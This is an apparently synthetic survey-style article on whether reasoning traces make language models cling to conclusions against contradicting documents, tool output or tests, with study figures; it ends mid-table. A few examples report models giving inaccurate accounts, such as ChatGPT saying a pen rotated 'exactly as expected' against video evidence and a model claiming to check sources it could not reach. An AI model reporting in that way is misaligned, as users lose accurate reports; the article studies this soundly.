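# Long Reasoning Chains and Resistance to Contradicting Evidence in Language Models

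## What it means for a model to resist evidence

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and they call a model trained to produce a long one a reasoning model. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever ways of writing led to correct answers. Reasoning models do better than ordinary ones on many kinds of problems, including mathematics and programming.

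Sometimes, though, a model reasons its way to an answer, receives evidence against it, and gives the answer anyway. In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) altered a passage about the television host Jimmy Fallon to give a different birthplace, and had Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, reason from it to a conclusion. When they restored the original passage and let the model finish, it repeated the conclusion from the altered text. The contradicting evidence can also come from a test. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT predicted that a pen held at one end would swing downward, received live video of the pen staying level, and answered that it had rotated "exactly as expected".

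A stale conclusion is one that stays in the reasoning trace after the current evidence has stopped supporting it. The opposite behaviour, evidence-following, is giving the answer that the current evidence supports even though some other source supports a different one. *BeliefScope* (2026) separates inputs that change the information a judgement is based on from inputs that only apply social pressure. A user who types "are you sure?" five times has supplied very little new evidence, so a model that keeps its answer is hardly resisting evidence.

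Researchers want to know whether long reasoning itself causes a model to resist evidence, or whether the cause is something else that tends to accompany it.

### How a model's own text becomes its input

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces them one at a time. In the notation that Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, use, each new token is a draw from a probability distribution,

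$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything the model has written so far, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. The reasoning trace is part of *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub>. Once the model has written "so the answer must be Boston", that sentence helps to determine every later token, by the same mechanism as the question does. Nothing in the formula marks the sentence as provisional. If the model is to treat it as provisional, it has to have learned to do so.

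A model's context is everything it can read when it answers: the question, any documents, and its own earlier text. Its weights are a separate source that holds stored knowledge (often called "parametric knowledge"), which is what the model learned in training and can state without a document. Reading a document does not change the weights, so the document and the weights can hold different answers. Researchers call such a disagreement between sources a knowledge conflict. Jeripity Venkata (2026) built such conflicts from simple facts in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*. For example, one document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician, while the models' training data described him as an amateur astronomer who co-discovered a comet. A reasoning trace adds a third source, which can disagree with both the document and the weights.

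Agents make the context longer and add more kinds of text to it. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls a tool, reads the result, and acts again. The program around the model, which formats the prompts and runs the tool calls, is the scaffold (some developers say "harness"). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent handles a request to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model writes its reasoning and then a command to print the file. The scaffold runs the command and appends the reasoning, the command and the printed file to the prompt, in that order, and the model reads the whole prompt again before its next step. The old prompt is always an exact prefix of the new one, so if the model predicted one test result and gets another, the reasoning behind the prediction is still in the prompt above the actual result.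 An agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and tool outputs on one task.

This arrangement has a limit because a model can only process so many tokens at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Other scaffolds differ in what they keep, and these choices matter because a shortened history could keep a conclusion but omit the test output that contradicted it.

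Many recent models also have a thinking mode, a setting that switches the reasoning trace on or off without changing the weights. Jeripity Venkata ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same questions with thinking mode on and with it off.

### When keeping an answer is right

A model that dropped its answer whenever a document disagreed would be easy to fool. To say that a model resists evidence, then, one needs a standard for how far the evidence should have moved it. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4:1. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*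 (2003) sets it out,

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

A model can weigh contradicting evidence correctly and still keep its answer. Suppose it gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and only one rival answer is possible. The model then reads a document that is ten times as likely to exist if the rival is correct. The odds on its original answer fall from 4:1 to 4:10, a probability of 0.29, so it should switch. If the document favours the rival by only 1.5 to 1, the odds fall to 4:1.5, a probability of 0.73, so the model should keep its answer with slightly less confidence. An observer who saw only the final answers would record this second case as resistance, even though the model had updated correctly.

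These likelihood ratios can be expressed as the reliability of a source. If a source chooses between two answers and is right with probability *r*, its answer has a likelihood ratio of *r* to 1 − *r*. A source that is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5:1, and one that is right about 91% of the time has a ratio of 10:1. For a model with 0.8 confidence in its answer, the break-even point is a source that is right 80% of the time. The model should switch to the source's answer when the source is more likely to be right than the model is, provided that the model's confidence is well calibrated and the source's mistakes are independent of the model's.

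With more than two possible answers it also matters what kind of mistakes the source makes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the general form. Let *e* be the probability that the source, when it is wrong, gives this particular wrong answer. The likelihood ratio in favour of the answer it names is then

**r / ((1 − r) × e)**

If the 60% source's errors are scattered, so that only one in ten is this particular wrong answer, the ratio is 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.1), or 15:1. A model that gave its own answer 4:1 odds over this rival should now favor the rival. If the source nearly always makes the same mistake, *e* is close to one, and the ratio falls back towards 1.5:1.

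Kawada and Kellis illustrate the practical problem with a broken calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, instead of 127. Checking the last digit would catch 138 but not 137, so the model has to redo the sum or decide how far to trust the calculator. The calculator is useless if the model always overrules it, but always deferring to it means accepting all its errors.

A model can also misjudge the source of the evidence. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts how the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 of the current date in November 2025. The model dismissed his news articles and screenshots as fakes, and accepted the date only after he turned on its search tool. Some suspicion of uploaded images is reasonable, since users can forge them. The model's prior belief about the date was harder to justify. Its training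 data stopped in 2024, and people use models after training ends, so its stored knowledge of the current date deserved almost no confidence even before Karpathy presented any evidence.

When experimenters state the source's reliability, they can compare a model's update directly with the Bayesian one. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model tested updated too little, though larger models followed Bayes' rule more consistently. But Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found the opposite in Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice from a second model whose accuracy was stated. When the advice contradicted an answer that the model could no longer see, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes'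 rule called for. So language models in general are neither stubborn nor gullible. A single repeated answer is also far from enough to show belief entrenchment, which is a systematic tendency to update towards what one already believed, whatever the evidence.

### Four candidate causes

A reasoning model could keep an answer it should have dropped for at least four reasons. The length of the trace may itself be the cause. Training for reasoning may have changed how the model treats outside information. Having a conclusion already written in the context may have an effect, regardless of the reasoning that came before it. Or the model may never have had the evidence to reason from, because it failed to find the relevant line or to copy it correctly.

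Asking the model which of these causes drove its answer does not help much. Jeripity Venkata collected 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions, and compared the written reasoning after removing phrases such as "the document says". The reasoning in these pairs was nearly as similar (0.78, where 1 is identical) as reasoning that led to the same answer (0.82). If the reasoning reads much the same whichever way the model decides, we cannot use it to identify what drove the decision, and we need experiments to separate the causes.

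| Candidate cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | How much the model writes before answering | Model, question and evidence |
| Training for reasoning | The weights, before and after that training | Question, evidence and any trace already in the context |
| A written conclusion | Whether an earlier answer is visible, or whether the evidence agrees with it | Model and the rest of the context |
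| Failure to find or copy the evidence | Whether the model looks the item up before or after reasoning | Document and item to look up |

Turning thinking mode on and off has the advantage of keeping the weights constant, but it therefore can't show what training did to them. It also changes two things at once, because turning the trace on adds length and normally a written conclusion. Varying the reasoning effort is cleaner, since both settings produce a trace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In one high-effort trace, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" with no new information in between. Across SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high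 effort. Part of that shift occurs because a guess at a given point falls proportionally earlier in a longer text. Growing surer of a guess is also not the same as rejecting a document that refutes it.

The word "overthinking" has two meanings in this literature. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, use it for spending a great deal of computation on easy problems, and the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) similarly defines it as needlessly long or redundant reasoning. In studies of agents, it usually means relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback, as in *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025). The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the survey itself cites Cuadron and colleagues in support of its own definition. A model that writes a page about 2 + 3 and answers 5 has wasted computation but has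 not ignored any evidence. An agent can overthink in the second sense in just two lines if it decides that its fix must work and stops without running the test.

The effect of reasoning training is harder to isolate than that of length. A popular reasoning model and a popular ordinary one usually also differ in size, data and developer, so comparing them cannot show the effect of training alone. The better comparison gives the same evidence and the same ready-made trace to two models descended from the same base model, only one of which was trained for reasoning. If each model wrote its own trace, the reasoning model would write more, and the comparison would mix the effects of training and length.

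The simplest way to test the effect of the written conclusion is to leave out the long trace. In the latitude task, Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its own first answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others. On average across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing a short answer was therefore enough to make the model much less likely to change it. In a separate task, where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, the experimenters displayed a wrong answer as though the model had given it. The model abandoned that answer about three-quarters of the time, so mere copying does not explain the effect. A similar experiment with a reasoning model keeps the trace fixed and swaps the evidence, as Li and colleagues did with Fallon's birthplace.

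The last candidate is a failure to retrieve the evidence, which happens before the model can weigh it. Whitecross and Rahimi gave five open models a long dictionary of keys and values. The prompt either named the key to look up or gave a mathematics problem whose solution identified the key. The models could still solve the problems, but they returned the right value much less often than when the prompt named the key. Even when the experimenters inserted the correct key and the exact text leading up to its value into the output partway through, the models often made up the value. The resulting answer contradicts the document, so it looks the same as a refusal to believe the document. A simple check is to ask the model to quote the relevant passage. If it quotes the passage correctly and still gives the old answer, the failure lies in how it used the evidence. If it misquotes the passage,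 more persuasive evidence is unlikely to help.

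## Stored knowledge against retrieved documents

Researchers studied knowledge conflicts for several years before reasoning models existed. The models in those experiments usually gave only short answers, so the results show how often models disregard documents when they don't produce a long reasoning trace.

### How to build a conflict

The best-known method is entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). The experimenters start with a question and a passage that contains the answer, and keep the question only if the model answers it correctly. They then replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, usually of the same type, and ask the question again.

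One of Longpre and colleagues' questions asks whom the US fought in World War I. The original passage describes the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, and the edited passage replaces Germany with Taiwan. A model that answers "Taiwan" has followed the edited passage, and one that answers "Germany" has used its stored knowledge. Longpre and colleagues checked whether the model gave the original answer with the original passage in its prompt. Many later studies ask the question without a passage, which is better evidence that the answer comes from the model's weights.

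The usual score is the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of edited passages on which the model gives the original answer and *p*<sub>s</sub> is the share on which it gives the substitute. Suppose that out of 100 edited passages a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20/70, or about 29%, and the 30 other answers drop out. This omission matters because such answers were common. When an edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". So a low ratio doesn't guarantee that the model read the passage properly.

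### From stubborn models to receptive ones

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions, each paired with a retrieved passage. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on edited versions of the training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in training. The model therefore gave its stored answer instead of the passage's mainly when it had been trained on that answer. On questions close to the training data, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

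Models also ignored passages more often when the passages they had trained on were less likely to contain the answer. Ignoring passages is a sensible thing to learn from bad ones, and the result suggests that the tendency was partly learned and that training can change it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, objected that swapping names produces incoherent text. In their example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" left a sentence in which London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which is hard to call stubborn because half of the sentence still supports that answer.

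Instead, they asked eight models each question with no document, recorded each model's answer and the background it gave, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage from scratch supporting a rival answer. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after rereading its own background text. The models often kept their original answers when shown name-swapped passages but switched when shown the fluent ones. The same models were tested on both kinds of passage, so differences between models can't explain the result. With two fluent opposing passages and nothing else, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

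The results changed when the models saw evidence on both sides. With one passage for each answer, the ratio was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. Even with two passages against one, GPT-4 favoured its stored answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but that conclusion is premature in Bayesian terms, because two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out and a model should then return to whichever answer it favoured before. A stronger criticism is that GPT-4's stored answers deserved little weight, since it answered only about half of the PopQA questions correctly without documents. The comparison is also confounded, because each model had written the passage supporting its own answer, while ChatGPT had written the opposing one.

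The effect of passage order is harder to justify. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its stored answer came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage did, while GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

*Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) is the most recent test of coherence and covers 31 models. The basic prompt is a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about the capital. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But coherent support may not fully explain the increase. In Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In newer model families, the same filler often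 lowered it.

### Three situations, one sentence of evidence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the earlier studies disagree because they put models in different situations. When a document stands alone (Regime 1), its quality should matter most. When the model sees a document that contradicts an answer it has already given (Regime 2), how well it knows the fact should matter most. When the instructions specify which source to use (Regime 3), they should decide the outcome.

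The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, split into three groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. The contradicting evidence was always a single confident sentence. For the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed, it named David Nutter as the director. In Regime 1, this sentence came before the question. In Regime 2, the model's earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own turn, and the user then reported that a new source contradicted it. For Regime 3, Jeripity Venkata took 100 questions and told the models to use either only the document or only their own knowledge.

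The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
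| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Apart from Llama, the models almost always accepted a lone sentence, even about famous subjects. Most resisted more once their own answer was in the conversation. DeepSeek's figures exaggerate this increase, because about a quarter of its answers in that condition endorsed neither source. The added resistance fits the latitude task of Kumaran and colleagues, where a visible short answer had a similar effect. It may not be due entirely to the visible answer, though, because only the second condition included the phrase about a new source disagreeing.

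GPT-5.5 also adopted the false answer less often when its earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own turn (84.0%) than when the user reported that answer in the same message as the false sentence (98.2%).

### How well known the fact is

Models are trained on more text about famous subjects, so fame is a natural proxy for how firmly a model has stored a fact. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given a passage supporting each side, favoured its stored answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions. In Jeripity Venkata's data, Llama's odds of adopting the false answer after giving its own answer fell from about 5.5:1 for obscure subjects to 1.2:1 for famous ones. Across the five models, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views reduced those odds by 31% to 40%. The number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, a rough measure of how unsettled the facts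 are, did not predict whether models adopted the false answer.

Some of this resistance is useful. In the version where the user reported Llama's earlier answer, Llama adopted the false sentence less often on questions it had originally got right (56.6%) than on those it had got wrong (83.0%). The other four models showed no significant difference of this kind.

Fame is not a predictor in every model, though. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each country's name appears in ordinary text and found the expected pattern in 17 of their 31 models. It disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Models trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or the estimate may not match the training text of those two models, which their developer has not released.

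Larger models also tended to rely more on memory in this study, partly because the smallest models often couldn't name the correct author of a book even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no stored answer to rely on.

### What the task calls for

Most of these experiments assume that the model ought to follow the document. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied that assumption while keeping the conflict the same. They took questions with more than one documented answer and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. Each model then saw a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an absurd one, such as a passage claiming that a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

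The tasks differed in which source the model had to use. For example, one model's stored answer was that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, but the passage listed IT, medicine, engineering and trading. The correct answer was the passage's list if the task was to answer from the passage, fishing if it was to answer from memory, and both if it was to combine the sources. In the simplest task, the model only had to copy out the relevant sentence.

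Passages that contradicted stored knowledge did little harm to copying but considerable harm to other tasks. On tasks that called for memory, GPT-5.2 relied too much on the document. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. On tasks that called for the document alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones because it gave the document too little weight.

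Sun and colleagues tried stricter instructions on two smaller models, but the pattern persisted. Adding an explanation of why the passage was right raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on document tasks from 28.5% to 42.2% but lowered its accuracy on memory tasks from 18.4% to 6.4%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jeripity Venkata, whose five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. The test material probably explains the difference. A sentence that names a film's director leaves nothing to interpret, whereas Sun and colleagues gave models whole passages, some of them absurd, and asked them to choose among four options.

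The same problem can affect the grading of such experiments, because many researchers use a language model as the grader. Sun and colleagues describe a question about whether toothache can be treated at home, paired with a passage that recommended motor oil. The reference answer was "yes", and the tested model also said yes, repeating the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was only supposed to compare the response with the reference answer.

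### Does the three-regime account predict anything?

The framework makes predictions only if one can assign a case to a regime before seeing the result. That is easy in Regime 3, where the instructions name the source. Models can be expected to mostly follow instructions, so the poor compliance of Llama and DeepSeek is the more interesting result. The Regime 2 prediction, that fame will matter once a model has given its own answer, is riskier. Results from four of the five models clearly supported it. In Gemini the difference was 1.5 points, and it was no longer statistically significant under some ways of counting hedged answers.

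Regime 1 has weaker support. Jeripity Venkata never varied document quality, so the claim that quality decides the outcome rests on comparing Longpre and colleagues with Xie and colleagues. That comparison uses a single rate of 47% for how often models in the Longpre study kept the stored answer. But the rate in that study ranged from 1.5% to at least 50%, depending on the model's size and its familiarity with the question, so there is no single rate to explain. The side-by-side test by Xie and colleagues is much better evidence for the claim.

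If a document stands alone, fame should also make little difference. Llama did not fit this prediction, and the paper's main explanation is that Llama's stored knowledge was strong enough to compete without any prompting. The commercial models did not show the expected resistance when they were told what they had said before, and the paper suggested that studies using this method may really belong to Regime 1. In both cases the paper chose the regime to fit the behaviour, which makes the framework very hard to refute.

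The 31-model study is a useful outside check because its prompts put a single false statement before the question, as in Regime 1. Fame still mattered in more than half of the models, although many of these were older models that had not been trained as chatbots. The wording of the question mattered even more. Switching from a plain question to the opening "Of course, the capital of ... is" changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by 95 percentage points, even though the false statement stayed the same. The three regimes give no reason to expect this effect. The framework works better as a list of conditions that experimenters should hold constant than as a theory of which source a model will follow.

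### When the opposing source is a tool

Output from a calculator or search engine can also contradict stored knowledge. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models each question twice, once using only memory and once using only tools, and counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The conflict rate ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for a small model based on Llama 3. In many of these conflicts, using tools did not correct a wrong answer from memory. For QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, only the tool-based answer was right on 5.6% of all questions, while only the memory-based answer was right on 33.4%. Errors in the tool-based answers include mistakes the model made in calling the tool or reading its output.

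The researchers then showed the models both answers and asked them to resolve the conflict. When only the tool-based answer was right, GPT-4o chose the answer from memory 41.9% of the time. When only the answer from memory was right, it chose the tool-based one 41.7% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore only slightly better than chance (50%) at telling which source to trust. Among the conflicts where exactly one answer was right, always trusting the tool would have been correct about 73% of the time, while GPT-4o's choices were correct roughly 58% of the time. The same rule would have lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy, because its answers from memory were right more often than its tool-based ones.

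Conflicts were most frequent in mathematics and other technical subjects and least frequent in the humanities and social sciences. They also reduced accuracy more in mathematics, by an average of 4.5 points compared with 0.5 elsewhere. This is unfortunate because arithmetic is where the result from a correctly used calculator should most clearly override the model's own answer.

Cheng and colleagues tried several ways to lower the conflict rate. Warning GPT-4o about possible misinformation only reduced its rate from 14.1% to 13.8%, and rephrasing information as somebody's opinion raised it to 14.7%. Retrieving extra documents helped most, reducing it to 11.5%. For QwQ, retrieval reduced the rate from 75.4% to 55.7%. A lower conflict rate does not necessarily mean more correct answers, because two sources can agree on a wrong one.

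### Familiarity without copying

A model's accuracy may drop on altered documents for reasons other than answering from stored knowledge. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored knowledge explains such drops in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, while keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning that each question required.

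All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, and the largest drop for any model on any type of question was 15.7 points. But when the models failed a reasoning question about an invented version, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar material evidently helps models reason in some way that has little to do with recalling stored facts. For the three models that Tighidet and colleagues highlight, accuracy was lowest when about half of the details were invented and somewhat higher when all of them were, so a mixture of real names and false facts may be harder to reason about than pure fiction.

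This weakens any study that reports only accuracy, including parts of *Task Matters*. To show that a model resisted a document, experimenters need to count how often it gives the stored answer, not just how often it is wrong.

### The baseline for long reasoning

Of these results, Jeripity Venkata's give the clearest figures for current models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a single contradicting sentence 99.1% of the time, and 85.1% of the time when it had already given its own answer. So if a reasoning model fails to switch in 15% of similar cases, its long trace may have had no effect. For famous subjects, even a 28% failure rate would not be unusual. Jeripity Venkata doesn't report whether thinking mode was on, so these figures may already include some reasoning. The results from Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, by contrast, predate reasoning models.

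Training a model for reasoning does not necessarily make it rely more on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues compared versions of Ministral-3, a family of open models from the French company Mistral. They classified the first ten tokens of each answer, too few to contain a long reasoning trace. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the version trained to follow instructions used memory 20.9 points more often than the base model, and the version trained for reasoning used it 5.0 points less often.

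## What changes when reasoning is switched on or lengthened

Two studies come close to changing only how much a model reasons while showing it the same contradicting documents, and neither found a large effect. Other studies vary the reasoning without showing any documents, or compare different models on the same documents. These suggest possible effects of reasoning, but provide weaker evidence about whether it makes a model resist contradicting evidence.

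### The same documents with and without a trace

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model, the reasoning model R1 and the ordinary model V3. For each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o-mini wrote a false passage and the wrong answer it supported. With these passages, R1 and V3 each gave the wrong answer 78% of the time. When the passage was irrelevant to the question, R1 answered that it didn't know in 94% of cases and V3 in 93%.

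One false passage claimed that the Arctic Circle crosses mainland Norway at Oslo. R1's trace put the circle at about 66°33′N and Oslo at around 59°55′N, and placed the real crossing near the Saltfjellet mountains. But R1 treated the question as one about the passage, concluded "I have to go with what's written there", and answered Oslo. Since it had recalled the right facts, it seems to have followed the apparent instructions rather than been persuaded.

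The results give no sign that reasoning made R1 more stubborn, but the experiment was a weak test of long reasoning. R1's responses to the false passages averaged only 219 tokens, about 20 more than its responses to correct ones. With 100 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points. The researchers also didn't limit the test to questions that the models could answer from memory, so some of the false passages may not have contradicted anything the models knew.

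In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata compares thinking modes while keeping the weights the same. The comparison uses 200 PopQA questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. Each of the study's eight models saw a false sentence about each subject in three situations: after its own earlier answer, with an instruction to use only the document, and with an instruction to use its own knowledge.

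With thinking mode on, Claude gave the false answer in 262 of 600 responses, compared with 284 when it was off. Gemini gave it slightly more often with thinking mode on, in 298 responses compared with 286. These totals include 200 prompts that told the models to use only the document, which every model did 95% to 99% of the time. On the other 400 prompts, Claude therefore followed the document 14 to 30 fewer times with thinking mode on, and Gemini followed it 4 to 20 more times. Both changes are under 8 percentage points.

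When the models avoided the false answer, they did not always give the correct one. When the false sentence about an obscure subject came after the model's own answer, Claude gave neither the correct nor the false answer 46% of the time with thinking mode off and 48% with it on. Gemini's figures were 51% and 50%.

This comparison is also a limited measure of the effect of reasoning because every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in the visible response, even when thinking mode was off. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a separate trace before an answer that already includes reasoning. The effect of going from no reasoning to some could be larger.

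### Longer reasoning without a document

Researchers have varied reasoning length more thoroughly on questions that models must answer from memory. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* covers 14 reasoning models. Depending on the model, the researchers raised its effort setting, gave it a larger token budget, or inserted "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning.

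Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. But Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer.

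Most of these changes occurred because the models became more or less likely to answer. Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong only at high effort, it had declined to answer 95.0% at low effort. Longer reasoning therefore mostly led it to guess where it had previously abstained, and seldom replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In Grok-3 mini, by contrast, 93.1% of the wrong answers that disappeared at high effort became refusals to answer.

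The trace in which gpt-oss-20b became "fairly sure" of the year 2005 shows how this can happen. The question was when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had recognised a particular researcher. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it proposed 2005, wrote about checking the researcher's CV and the association's list of fellows, and grew more confident, although it had no tools to check either. The study's account of confirmation bias relies on traces from this one fairly small model, and none of the questions came with a contradicting document.

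The researchers also give a theoretical reason why longer reasoning should not help with facts that the model never learned. Let *A* be the correct answer, *p̂* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes, and *R̂* its final answer. For any given question,

$$I(A;\hat{R}) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;\hat{p})$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model produces the trace from its weights and the answer from its trace, and no information about *A* enters along the way. If the weights contain nothing about when the association recognised someone, a trace of any length leaves the model guessing, and its confidence should not rise.

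A document or a search tool removes this limit because it brings in outside information. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. Long reasoning evidently did not stop GPT-5 mini from using what it found. But the model could also use the extra computation to search more, so the result does not show how it would treat a fixed set of documents.

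### Better recall as a reason to resist

The inequality limits what the weights contain, but a model may not be able to retrieve all of it on the first attempt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but can't readily recall. One example is the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model may fail to name Oasis even if it can say where Oasis first played.

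The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could reproduce it from the text preceding it in the original article. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. The questions tested the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking mode they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

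In reasoning models, thinking mode recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with at most about 20% of facts that were not stored. It also made repeated answers to a question more consistently correct, which suggests the models were not just making more varied guesses. The benefit was largest for rare facts. Among facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, thinking mode improved recall by 20.1 points for the least popular subjects and 11.3 for the most popular.

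Calderon and colleagues did not use contradicting documents, but their results suggest how reasoning could increase resistance. If a document names the wrong band, a model that recalls Oasis in its trace can compare that answer with the document's, while a model that can't recall the right band has little basis for rejecting the document. This resistance would be useful here, but it would do harm if the document were correct and the recalled fact were out of date, such as the name of a current officeholder.

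Whether a model should resist contradicting evidence more after reasoning depends on how much the reasoning improves its answers. The test-time scaling study compared several models with thinking off and at a low thinking setting. The table gives their SimpleQA results and the share of attempted answers that were correct, which was calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Correct, thinking off (%) | Wrong, thinking off (%) | Correct, thinking on (%) | Wrong, thinking on (%) | Share of attempts correct, off → on |
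|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 24.5 | 41.4 | 14.9 | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 82.4 | 22.1 | 40.6 | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 29.1 | 22.4 | 48.1 | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 37.5 | 25.9 | 46.3 | 38% → 36% |
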